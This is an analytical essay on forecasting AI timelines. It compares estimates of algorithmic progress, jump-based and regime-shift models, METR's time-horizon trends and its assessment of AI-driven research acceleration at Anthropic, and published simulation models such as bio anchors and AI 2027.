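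The 7.2× figure is for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training). At 10²² FLOP the estimate is 6.6×. The model assumes the same percentage reduction in loss for small and large runs, so the similarity of the two estimates doesn't show that the transformer's advantage is the same at every scale.

They also tested whether progress changed speed, by allowing one rate before the start of a chosen year and another after it. Progress was much faster after the split when the chosen year was 2017, but usually only slightly faster for other years from 2016 to 2020. They found no strong evidence of a drastic acceleration, but the test had low statistical power and could easily have missed a moderate one. The test also compares rates rather than levels, so a single jump in 2017, the year the transformer appeared, might look like faster growth afterwards.

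The average rate is in doubt too. Epoch AI reports Parker Whitfill's objection that the model treats every company's software as equally good at any given date. This could bias the estimate in either direction, and the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

### An advantage that grows with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the source of these gains by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small transformers and reversed later improvements one at a time, such as newer ways of encoding word order or normalising signals inside the network. Most of these improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

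The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the switch from the older LSTM design, predicted a total of 21.7×, but the actual total was 7.9×, about a third less on a log scale. This experiment suggests that the jump model overstates combined gains, because it assumes that every breakthrough keeps its full value when combined with the others.

The most important result came from training LSTMs and transformers at many sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. For both designs, the part of the loss that training can remove falls as a power of compute, C. The power is −0.067 for LSTMs and −0.093 for modern transformers. To match a transformer, an LSTM therefore needs extra compute by a factor proportional to

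C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

The transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM more than doubles with each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9× at a low level of performance and 29× at a higher one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2017 gives about 77×. For 2023, with runs of about 10²² FLOP, the advantage of early transformers over LSTMs is 352×.

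A second change also helped more at large scale. Developers had followed a rule by Kaplan and colleagues that put too much of any extra compute into larger models and too little into more training data. The later "Chinchilla" rule increased both equally, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this improved efficiency by another 3.7×. On a log scale, these two changes account for 88% of the total 3,360× gain by 2023, and the transformer alone accounts for 72%. Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's share at 20%.

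This makes progress look much more concentrated in a few ideas, but it relies on an extrapolation that Epoch AI notes covers about five orders of magnitude of compute. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping performance at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Researchers have also spent much less effort on scaling LSTMs than transformers, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the progress in each of these checks, so that conclusion is more robust than the 352× estimate.

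Better training data is the main rival explanation for fast measured progress. Epoch AI argued in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by a growing advantage at scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives similar evidence from smaller models. It reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 by 2026, or about 2.5× a year at a fixed and modest level of performance. The switch from LSTMs to transformers can't have caused this gain, because GPT-2 was already a transformer.

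### Why a single multiplier misdescribes progress

Most forecasts assume that capability depends on effective compute, C = A × T, where A is software efficiency and T is training compute. Analysts can't observe A, so they calculate it as C/T. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues explain why this goes wrong if better algorithms help more at large scale. Their deliberately extreme alternative is

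C = min(A, T) × T

An algorithmic improvement now raises capability only while there is enough compute to use it. Suppose A and T are both 100, so C is 10,000. A breakthrough multiplies A by 30, to 3,000, but the smaller of A and T is still 100, so capability doesn't change. The next year compute doubles to 200 and C rises to 40,000. An analyst who divides C by T would conclude that software efficiency had doubled that year, even though nobody had invented anything in that time. The measured gains would continue at the pace of compute growth until T reached 3,000.

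*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a hypothetical in which a single discovery looks like years of smooth progress. Real algorithms are less extreme, since the transformer was already better at the small scales that Gundlach and colleagues tested.

The measured rate also depends on which old algorithm the analyst uses for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows about 63% a year as compute increases, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at about 2×, so its growth rate is zero. Both figures are correct, but a forecaster has to measure the required gain and the yearly rate against the same algorithm. In the baseline example, the milestone needs 1,000 times today's efficiency, so a 3×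 trend measured against LSTMs would be too fast.

This dependence on scale may be partly a choice. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers have had rapidly growing compute, which gave them good reason to look for methods that work well in large runs and the means to test them. If compute stopped growing, they might focus on methods that work better in small runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the past importance of scale as only weak evidence that projections from past progress are invalid. That seems about right for the average rate of progress, but scale dependence matters much more for the size of individual jumps.

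### Reasoning training

The best recent candidate for a jump is reasoning training, which OpenAI introduced with its o1 model in 2024. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates the gain by calculating how much more pre-training compute the earlier model GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. It fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's models at different amounts of compute, finds the point on the curve that matches o1's score, and divides the compute at that point by GPT-4o's. On a test of PhD-level science questions, the estimate was about 9×. Across several mathematics and science tests and pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central value of about 10×.

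Some of this gain comes from spending more compute when the model answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, which allowed Epoch AI to separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer thinking. If this model is essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training, the two contributed about equally. A tenfold gain split equally on a log scale is about 3.2× from each. Extended thinking also made the model produce 10 to 20 times as much text, so a forecaster who cares about the cost of running AI as well as training it should use a smaller jump than 10×.

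The gain also depends on the task. About 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, including one where the model guesses where a photograph was taken. Mathematics improved much more, probably because a computer can easily check answers and reward correct ones during training. Byrnes's objection to treating this kind of change as an efficiency gain is somewhat persuasive here, because a very large estimate refers to a hypothetical training run that may need more text than exists.

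Broader data give jumps of a similar size. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, which rises by an estimated 0.168 whenever the natural logarithm of training compute rises by 1. GPT-4o scored 1.77 and the strongest version of o1 scored 2.28, a difference of 0.51, which is equivalent to multiplying training compute by e^(0.51/0.168), or about 21. For Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 1.97 and 2.22, the same calculation gives 4.4×. These comparisons include any other improvements between the models. The slope of 0.168 also comes from only three families of models, with separate estimates from 0.12 to 0.20, so the figure for o1 could be anywhere from 13× to 70×.

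Even so, the jump hardly stands out in the trend. A line fitted to the best models' scores up to September 2024, just before reasoning models arrived, would have only slightly underestimated the following year's scores. Those scores were rising by 0.55 a year, partly because physical compute was growing. A 10× gain adds 0.39, or about eight months of progress at that pace. But a single jump can't explain a lasting acceleration, and Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that its capability index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before.

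Other improvements made after the main training run can also be large. Epoch AI lists a 2023 estimate by Davidson and others that individual techniques give gains of 5× to 30×. Many of these techniques help with only a narrow set of tasks, so counting each one as a general jump would greatly exaggerate how often breakthroughs happen.

### Jump sizes for the Poisson model

The table replaces the 30× jump in the Poisson model with these measurements. It keeps the arrival rate at 0.1 a year and the average growth at 3× a year, with compensation, so only the size of the jump changes. The smooth baseline gave 0.7% within three years and 6% after more than ten.

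| Advance used as the typical jump | Gain | Equivalent progress at 3× a year | Within 3 years | More than 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla rule, Gundlach and colleagues | 3.7× | 1.2 years | 1% | 6% |
| Transformer, Ho and colleagues | 7.2× | 1.8 years | 2% | 8% |
| Reasoning training, Epoch AI | 10× | 2.1 years | 3% | 9% |
| Transformer in small experiments, Gundlach and colleagues | 29× | 3.1 years | 5% | 14% |
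| Transformer at the compute of 2017, Gundlach and colleagues | 77× | 4.0 years | 8% | 20% |
| Transformer at the compute of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues | 352× | 5.3 years | 24% | 31% |

The chance of an early arrival varies from 2% to 24% depending on how one measures the same invention. The full range for reasoning training, 1× to 100×, puts the chance between 0.7% and 10%. If the ordinary trend is 10× a year, as Epoch AI guesses, every jump in the table represents less than half as many years of progress.

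The 352× figure is too large to use as a sudden jump, because the transformer's advantage was smaller in 2017 and grew as companies bought more compute. A better measure of the jump is the gain at the scale where developers first use a method in their largest models, with later growth counted as part of the trend. For the transformer, that gain is closer to 77×, or 7× if Ho and colleagues are right.

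The forecast depends on how often major jumps occur as well as how large they are. Suppose the transformer and reasoning training were the only two between 2012 and 2026, and that the 3× trend includes both. Jumps then arrive at a rate of 2/14, or about 0.14 a year. If both were worth about 8.5×, a middle value between 7.2× and 10×, the probability of reaching the milestone within three years is 3.5%, and the probability of waiting more than ten years is 9%. If the transformer was worth 77× and reasoning training 10×, and future jumps are equally likely to be either size, these probabilities rise to 8% and 18%. The disagreement about the transformer's size therefore roughly doubles both.

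For a method that works better at large scale, a fixed jump is only part of the effect. We can write its contribution to log efficiency t years after its introduction as

J(t) = J₀ + b ln(T(t) / T₀)

where J₀ is the initial gain, T₀ is the training compute at that time, T(t) is the compute t years later and b measures how strongly the advantage depends on scale. Suppose a new architecture is worth 8× at first and its advantage over today's methods grows 63% a year, as the transformer's did over the LSTM. After three years it is worth 35×, and after ten years more than 1,000×. If compute grows at half the previous log rate, the gain is about 17× after three years and 92× after ten. A breakthrough of this kind is a moderate jump followed by a long period of faster growth, and the second part depends on how much compute developers can buy.

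Small experiments can miss such a method. Gundlach and colleagues warn that in principle it could even look worse than existing methods at first. A laboratory might then have a major breakthrough without knowing it.

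## Whether the trend itself has changed speed

A smooth-trend forecast extends a past growth rate, and for AI that rate depends on when the data start. Measurements since 2019 give a much slower trend than measurements since 2024. The older rate is the better guide if the recent speedup was temporary, but if the faster pace lasts, even a forecast with no breakthrough term should give much earlier dates than the older rate implies.

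### METR's time horizons

The most widely used trend comes from METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR timed skilled people on software tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve for each model to show how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its fitted chance of success is 50%. From 2019 to early 2025, the best time horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3× a year. An exponential matched the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, so there was little sign of superexponential growth at that point. METR noted that the doubling time might have dropped to between three and five months in 2024, but it had only six data points for that estimate.

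Later data supported the faster rate. In January 2026 METR removed some flawed tasks and added longer ones, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, or growth of 6.9× a year. The choice of tasks can therefore change the estimate by about a fifth. *METR Time Horizons* gives an even faster recent pace, about 10× a year.

Individual measurements also rose quickly. METR estimated 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, 6 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5.2 in December, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But GPT-5.3-Codex, also from that February, reached only 6.5 hours, so the apparent speed depends a lot on which model holds the latest record.

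The series has since become hard to extend. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains that longer tasks are expensive to build and check. In METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure.

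A faster time-horizon trend implies an even larger acceleration in software efficiency. Whitfill and colleagues used a seven-month doubling time to calculate that efficiency grew 3.5× a year. With a doubling time of 131 days and the same compute growth, their formula gives about 18×, because it attributes all of the extra progress to software. This figure is probably too high, because the formula is based on older models, and reasoning training may turn compute into longer horizons at a different rate.

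### Explanations for the faster trend

Epoch AI's capability index began rising almost twice as fast in 2024. In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist split the trend by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) and found that most of the acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models did not speed up in the same way until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Each company therefore sped up once, and the two doublings do not combine into a fourfold speedup for the best models overall.

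A combined trend can accelerate when none of its parts do. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. The leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8× in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3–4× a year and Anthropic's 10×, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased. An index of the best available model also accelerates when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

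The simplest explanation for both companies' breaks is reinforcement learning (RL), the method behind reasoning training, which rewards a model for correct answers. If RL uses 1% of a company's training compute, raising its share to 50% multiplies RL compute by 50, on top of any growth in the total budget. After that, RL compute can grow only about as fast as the budget. *METR Time Horizons* therefore expects a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's break came from the same boost, a year later. The 2024 break gives some support to the RL explanation, because AI agents were then too weak to have caused it by helping researchers.

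RL could instead have started a lasting trend, with doubling times staying near four months, if developers keep finding new kinds of training to scale up. Under superexponential growth, doubling times would keep shrinking, and the most obvious reason would be AI speeding up its own research. All of these explanations fit the time-horizon data up to early 2026 reasonably well, but they imply very different forecasts for 2028.

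### Two S-curves multiplied together

A more pessimistic account comes from *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, which models the time horizon of a model released at time t as

h(t) = γ₁ · b(t) · [1 + γ₂ · r(t)]

Here b is the ability of the base model and r is the contribution of reasoning training, which is zero for models without it. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the scale. Both b and r follow S-curves, which grow almost exponentially at first, pass an inflection point and level off. Because the two multiply, rapid gains from reasoning could have kept the total rising after base models slowed down.

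The paper proves a more general result for any number of S-curves with evenly spaced turning points. Before the first turning point, every curve adds to the growth rate. Once a curve passes its turning point, it adds almost nothing, so the growth rate falls in stages until the total levels off. Growth stays exponential only if new curves keep replacing the old ones. On this view, anyone who extends METR's exponential is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that breakthroughs will continue at their past rate.

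The researchers fitted the model to 15 leading systems released up to November 2025. They placed the turning point in November 2024 for base models and in June 2026 for reasoning. The model's mean squared error was 204, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. A single S-curve with a turning point in June 2025 fit better than either, with an error of 27.

This comparison favours the S-curves, as the paper partly acknowledges. The researchers chose the single S-curve to minimise this error, whereas METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the time horizon. Squared errors in raw time depend almost entirely on the few newest models. METR also objects that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

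Newer models rule out the single S-curve. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling can't be much above 4.6 hours. GPT-5.2 exceeded that limit within four months, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached more than twice it. METR's new tasks can't explain the gap, since they raised the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 by only about 10%.

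The two-curve model is harder to reject because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026. Both forecasts were too low. Seven-month doublings from GPT-5 onwards would have given a time horizon of about four hours in February 2026, a third of the 12 hours that METR measured. The predicted plateau would have started just after METR's tasks became too easy to detect one, but Anthropic's internal scores kept rising quickly until October.

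It is still plausible that exponential growth needs new breakthroughs, because AI help with research could be a third S-curve. The two fitted turning points are about 18 months apart. If new curves arrive at random and at that average rate, there is a 14% chance of going three years without one. A single interval is very little evidence for the rate, but the chance of such a long gap is a good reason to keep some weight on a slow regime.

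### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had access to data on unreleased models, which outsiders normally lack. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

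The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but it wouldn't be surprised if the speedup were 1.3 or 3 times.

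METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Taking 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 gives a speed-up of 1.7, the figure that Lifland and colleagues used in their November forecast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If that is right, Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that progress rises in proportion to compute growth no longer holds, unless compute for experiments has grown much faster than compute for training.

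Ajeya Cotra of METR points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that software must have accelerated by more than the overall trend. In the earlier example, effective compute grows 15× a year, with 5× from training compute and 3× from software. Doubling that speed means 225× a year. If training compute still supplies 5×, software has to supply 45×, which is 3.5 times its old log growth rate. Cotra's own assumptions give 2.5 to 3 times. With software improving 45× a year, the baseline milestone would take 1.8 years.

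Cotra then estimates how much faster the researchers must be working. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, doubling research output with the same compute takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra estimates a speedup of roughly tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic employees informally reported a speedup of about twelvefold. Kwa (2026), also at METR, instead starts from the amount of code Anthropic staff merged per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa infers that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

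Outsiders can't check the most important part of METR's case. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks. The reasons for the 80% figure are also missing. METR was at least able to disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence.

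The acceleration itself seems better supported than its cause. METR accepts that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, when the trend changed. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, notes that two of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment named hiring as a major factor, and that another favoured an explanation that Anthropic redacted, labelled only as a non-AI factor. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that faster progress is informative whether or not AI caused it, because if AI added little research effort, each unit of effort must have produced more progress than expected.

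Reading a doubled slope as doubled speed also assumes that one AECI point means the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has this property, so whether progress looks exponential or slowing depends on the measure. This problem is serious when comparing 2019 with 2026, and less so when comparing two neighbouring periods on one index. However, METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are becoming saturated, meaning that models already get nearly everything right.

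### A step or a new slope

Anthropic's data can also support a jump. Mythos Preview belonged to a new, larger family of models and scored far above its predecessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a single step at Mythos with no later change in slope could fit the results of the public models alone, but that the internal models' results rule this out. dprkay redrew METR's graph with both a step at Mythos and a new slope, and found a good fit with a slope 1.63 times the old one. When the new slope started ten weeks later, to allow time for the model to affect research, the ratio was 1.69.

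This refit is a real example of compensation, because it removes the jump from the slope that a forecaster would extend. The jump is already part of today's capability, so it doesn't shorten the remaining distance. The next table applies each interpretation to the baseline, assuming that software efficiency sped up by the same factor as the index.

| Interpretation of the past year | Future speed compared with the old trend | Milestone within 3 years |
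|---|---|---|
| Step only | 1× | 0.7% |
| Step and steeper slope, dprkay | 1.63× | 20% |
| Steeper slope only, METR | 1.9× | 37% |

A one-time jump in efficiency is hard to tell apart from a lasting increase in its growth rate. For example, if efficiency has been growing 3× a year, a threefold overnight jump followed by a return to the old slope would bring it to 9× its starting level after one year. Doubling the log growth rate, to 9× a year, would bring it to the same level.

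| Time since the change | Total gain after a threefold step | Total gain with a doubled slope |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5.2× | 3× |
| 1 year | 9× | 9× |
| 18 months | 16× | 27× |
| 2 years | 27× | 81× |

A one-time step and a doubled slope can produce the same total progress after one year, so an analyst has to tell them apart by the path between the endpoints, where measurement error matters. Suppose a company releases four models a year, we know the old trend exactly, and each measurement of log efficiency has an error with a standard deviation of 0.5, or a factor of about 1.6. If the slope has doubled, a year of data will typically favour that explanation over the best-fitting step by only 2 to 1.

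A second year would raise those odds to more than 500 to 1 if all eight errors were independent. They probably aren't, because models released close together are scored on the same tests and share training methods. If all four models in a year have the same error, two years of data give odds of only about 3 to 1. If the slope becomes 50% steeper instead of doubling, reaching even 3 to 1 takes three years. In practice, analysts also don't know the date of the change and have to consider a step and a new slope together, as dprkay did. The split-date test by Ho and colleagues had the same difficulty with 2017.

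### Effects on mixture weights and the arrival rate

The earlier 80/10/10 mixture gave the doubled growth rate a weight of 10%. METR's result should increase that weight, but the size of the increase depends on which of METR's figures a forecaster uses. The table treats METR's range of 1.3 to 3 as an 80% interval, except in the first row, which uses only the statistical error in the AECI slope.

| Evidence used | New weight on the doubled rate | Milestone within 3 years |
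|---|---|---|
| 1.9×, statistical error only | over 99% | 44% |
| 2×, METR's wider range | 55% | 24% |
| 1.4× for all developers, equally wide range | 10% | 5% |

The last row barely changes the weight, for the same reason that a year of 5× growth barely changed it in the earlier example. The second row seems the most sensible for Anthropic, since a narrow statistical interval doesn't account for doubts about the benchmarks and the choice of start date. A forecast for the whole industry should probably put less weight on the fast regime. But if the overall trend has doubled in speed while compute growth hasn't changed, software is growing faster than the rate used for the doubled regime.

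These figures also assume that the fast growth lasts. If the growth rate doubles for one year and then returns to normal, the milestone comes one year earlier, the same effect as a threefold jump spread over that year. The three-year probability is then 7%, compared with 22% if the doubled rate lasts two years and 44% if it lasts all three. A forecaster who attributes the acceleration to scaling up RL should use the shorter durations. One who attributes it to AI help with research has a reason to expect it to continue. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Davidson, however, thinks a shortage of compute for experiments could slow progress later.

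AI could speed up routine improvements without making large breakthroughs more common, so their arrival rate, λ, has to be considered separately. In the compensated model with 30× jumps, the chance of reaching the milestone within three years was 5%. If only λ doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2 a year, the chance rises to 15%. If only the smooth part doubles in speed, the chance rises to 28%, and if both double, it rises to 43%.

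METR's evidence favours a larger increase in the smooth part than in λ. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described early signs that this could change soon. Faster coding and more experiments should also help people find big ideas, so keeping λ at 0.1 would be too cautious. But a year of faster benchmark gains gives very little information about events that happen once a decade. A forecaster who doubles λ because the trend's speed has doubled is mostly making an assumption about how AI helps research.

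## What published simulation models do about breakthroughs

None of the main simulation models of AI timelines has an arrival rate for breakthroughs. Modellers instead express uncertainty through the compute a milestone needs, the growth rate of software, the shape of the curve they extend, or manual corrections after the simulation has run. Any of these can assign more probability to very early dates, but errors in the smooth part of the models have usually moved the dates further than a term for breakthroughs would have.

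### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra published the best-known early model in 2020, while at Open Philanthropy. It estimates how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI with 2020 methods, and when a company could afford that much, given cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms. Nobody knew the requirement, so Cotra based several guesses, called anchors, on biology. One was the computation in a human brain. Another was the computation in the brains of all animals in evolutionary history, about 10⁴⁵ FLOP, compared with about 10²³ for training GPT-3. The weighted combination of these guesses was a very wide distribution, which gave a median date of around 2050.

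A wide distribution over the compute requirement can partly substitute for a jump term. A run that draws a requirement 30 times smaller finishes on the same date as a run that keeps the original requirement and has a 30× breakthrough along the way. But if a company later announces a 30× advance, a forecaster using the jump model can count it as one of the expected jumps, while a forecaster using Cotra's model can only take it as evidence that the growth rate was wrong.

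Cotra distinguished incremental progress from a "breakthrough" that would make an impossibly large training run feasible, but based the model's growth rate on incremental progress. The main source for that rate was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the compute needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition fell 44-fold in seven years. Cotra assumed slower progress than that, partly because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, and warned that this was the least researched part of the model.

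Underestimating growth in software efficiency turned out to be Cotra and Davidson's most consequential mistake. Scott Alexander's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten, uses a 2025 report card by John Crox to compare their inputs with later data. They had assumed that software efficiency would grow about 1.3× a year, but it grew about 3×. Effective compute grew 10.7× a year instead of the expected 3.6×, and the software error explains about three-quarters of that difference on a log scale. The thousandfold gain in the baseline example takes 6.3 years at 3× a year but would take 26 years at 1.3×.

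Cotra's model gave a probability below 10% to dates as early as today's typical median. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had pointed out that one reason was its use of a single value for algorithmic progress instead of a distribution. But an ordinary distribution might not have been enough. The actual log growth rate was 4.2 times the assumed one, which is almost five standard deviations above it with the baseline's spread of 0.3. Even with the spread of 0.54 from the confidence interval of Whitfill and colleagues, a rate that high has a probability of 0.4%. Cotra would have needed a spread of 1.1 to give it 10%.

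Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, made an objection more directly about breakthroughs. He argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a new paradigm first. Suppose the rate of finding a method that is sufficient by itself is 0.05 a year. The chance of having found one passes 50% after 14 years, so the median moves from 2050 to 2034, even if existing methods have no chance before then. A low rate has a large effect here because the smooth forecast leaves so many years in which to find such a method.

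Astral Codex Ten concludes that no such paradigm has appeared. The expected dates moved earlier because existing methods improved faster than Cotra assumed, and the change in trend around 2024 was too small to be the kind of shift Yudkowsky meant. A forecaster who had added Yudkowsky's term in 2020 would therefore have predicted better dates, but for the wrong reason. Cotra's median had moved to 2040 by 2022. In November 2026, Cotra wrote that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

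### Davidson's takeoff model and GATE

Davidson's 2023 model kept the idea of a compute requirement and added the feedback loop in which AI does part of the research. This moved the median from 2053 to 2043, by Astral Codex Ten's figures. Epoch AI's GATE model uses a similar method and gives 2034 with its median inputs. The structure of Davidson's model has held up much better than its inputs. When Crox reran it with the growth rates that Epoch AI had measured, it gave 2030.

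Both models treat software progress as the output of research effort, using what economists call semi-endogenous growth. A simple version is

dS/dt = R · S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency, R is research effort, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The equation never produces a jump, so Davidson had to allow for jumps using his own judgment.

A modeller could add a jump to S by hand, but the result may be surprising. The equation has the solution

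S(t)^β = S(0)^β + β ∫ R dt

so a jump today raises only the first term, and the second term becomes more important as research accumulates. In effect, the breakthrough uses up ideas, which makes the next ones harder to find.

Suppose β is 0.315, the value implied by Lifland's median inputs in a later model, and research effort grows 41% a year, just fast enough to keep software improving at 3× a year. A 30× breakthrough today would then bring the baseline milestone forward by about eight and a half months, compared with 3.1 years in the jump model.

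The right figure depends on the kind of breakthrough. If researchers would have made the same discoveries later through ordinary work, the smaller figure makes sense. If the breakthrough makes new ideas available, the modeller should leave the difficulty of research unchanged, which restores the 3.1 years. The choice between these two treatments can matter more than whether the jump is 10× or 30×, and a modeller could easily make it by accident. Feedback also reduces the loss, because better AI adds to R.

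### AI 2027's two methods

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent. The forecast behind it estimates when a leading company will have a superhuman coder, defined as an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The definition also requires that the company be able to run 30 copies for each of its human engineers.

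*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) made this estimate in two ways. The first extrapolates the trend in METR's time horizons. At the time, the best AI had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, and Lifland's median guess was that a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten years. Both forecasters' median for the current doubling time was 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time stays constant, a 45% chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each takes 10% more.

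This is a mixture of regimes like the 80/10/10 example, except that the regimes are shapes of curve. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes q times as long as the one before, n doublings take

T = d (1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q)

Going from 15 minutes to ten working years of 2,000 hours each takes 16.3 doublings. The next table gives the resulting waits, assuming AI does not speed up research. The last column uses 1,200 years, the top of Lifland's 80% interval for the requirement.

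| Curve | q | Wait for a 10-year horizon | Wait for a 1,200-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superexponential | 0.9 | 3.1 years | 3.4 years |
| Exponential | 1 | 6.1 years | 8.7 years |
| Subexponential | 1.1 | 14 years | 30 years |

The total wait on the superexponential curve cannot exceed 45 months, which is ten times the length of the first doubling. Making the requirement 120 times as high therefore adds only four months.

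The second method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR also gave to human experts. Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when AI would match the best humans on it, then added time for the gaps between those tasks and real work, such as handling large codebases and working without automatic feedback. The last gap covered anything the forecasters had not thought of. Lifland's median estimate for it was 5.5 months and Jurkovic's was 3 months, while professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave 14.7 months.

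The method represents each of these gaps with a lognormal distribution, which takes only positive values. The term for unknown factors can delay the milestone but can't bring it forward. To represent a breakthrough, the model would need to include some chance that several gaps close at once, or that one of them turns out not to exist. It does allow very fast progress once AI has matched the best humans on RE-Bench, when the 80% interval for the time-horizon doubling time runs from two weeks to 18 months.

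### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the forecast depends mainly on the choice of curve, and that the case for the superexponential curve was too weak to justify relying on it so heavily. The formula above supports the first claim. If the best AI of early 2025 could handle only one-second tasks instead of 15-minute ones, it would need 9.8 more doublings, which would add 44 months to the wait on an exponential curve but only five on the superexponential one. A forecast should depend more than that on how capable AI already is.

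Lifland's case for the superexponential curve is mostly conceptual. An AI that can do a 100-year project probably needs few new skills to do a 1,000-year one, whereas going from one-day to ten-day projects may require many. And if AI eventually beats people at tasks of every length, its time horizon must become infinite at some point, which can't happen under exponential growth. Lifland responded to criticism of the starting point by saying that anyone who lowers it a lot should also lower the probability of superexponential growth. That is reasonable, but users of the original model had to make this correction themselves.

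Lifland had already changed this part of the model in May 2025, in response to other feedback. In the new version, a quarter of the first method's runs begin with superexponential growth, and others can switch to it as their time horizons lengthen. This is the closest any published model comes to a regime-change term. Because the switch depends on the length of the time horizon, it represents skills carrying over to longer tasks better than it represents someone finding a new method.

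The switch moved the first method's median five months later and the second method's median one month earlier. Correcting the treatment of diminishing returns to research had a larger effect, shifting the medians by 13 and 8 months respectively. With all the changes, the first method's median went from August 2027 to February 2029, and the upper end of its 80% interval went from 2039 to 2052. titotal accepted that the new version dealt with some of the objections but thought most still applied.

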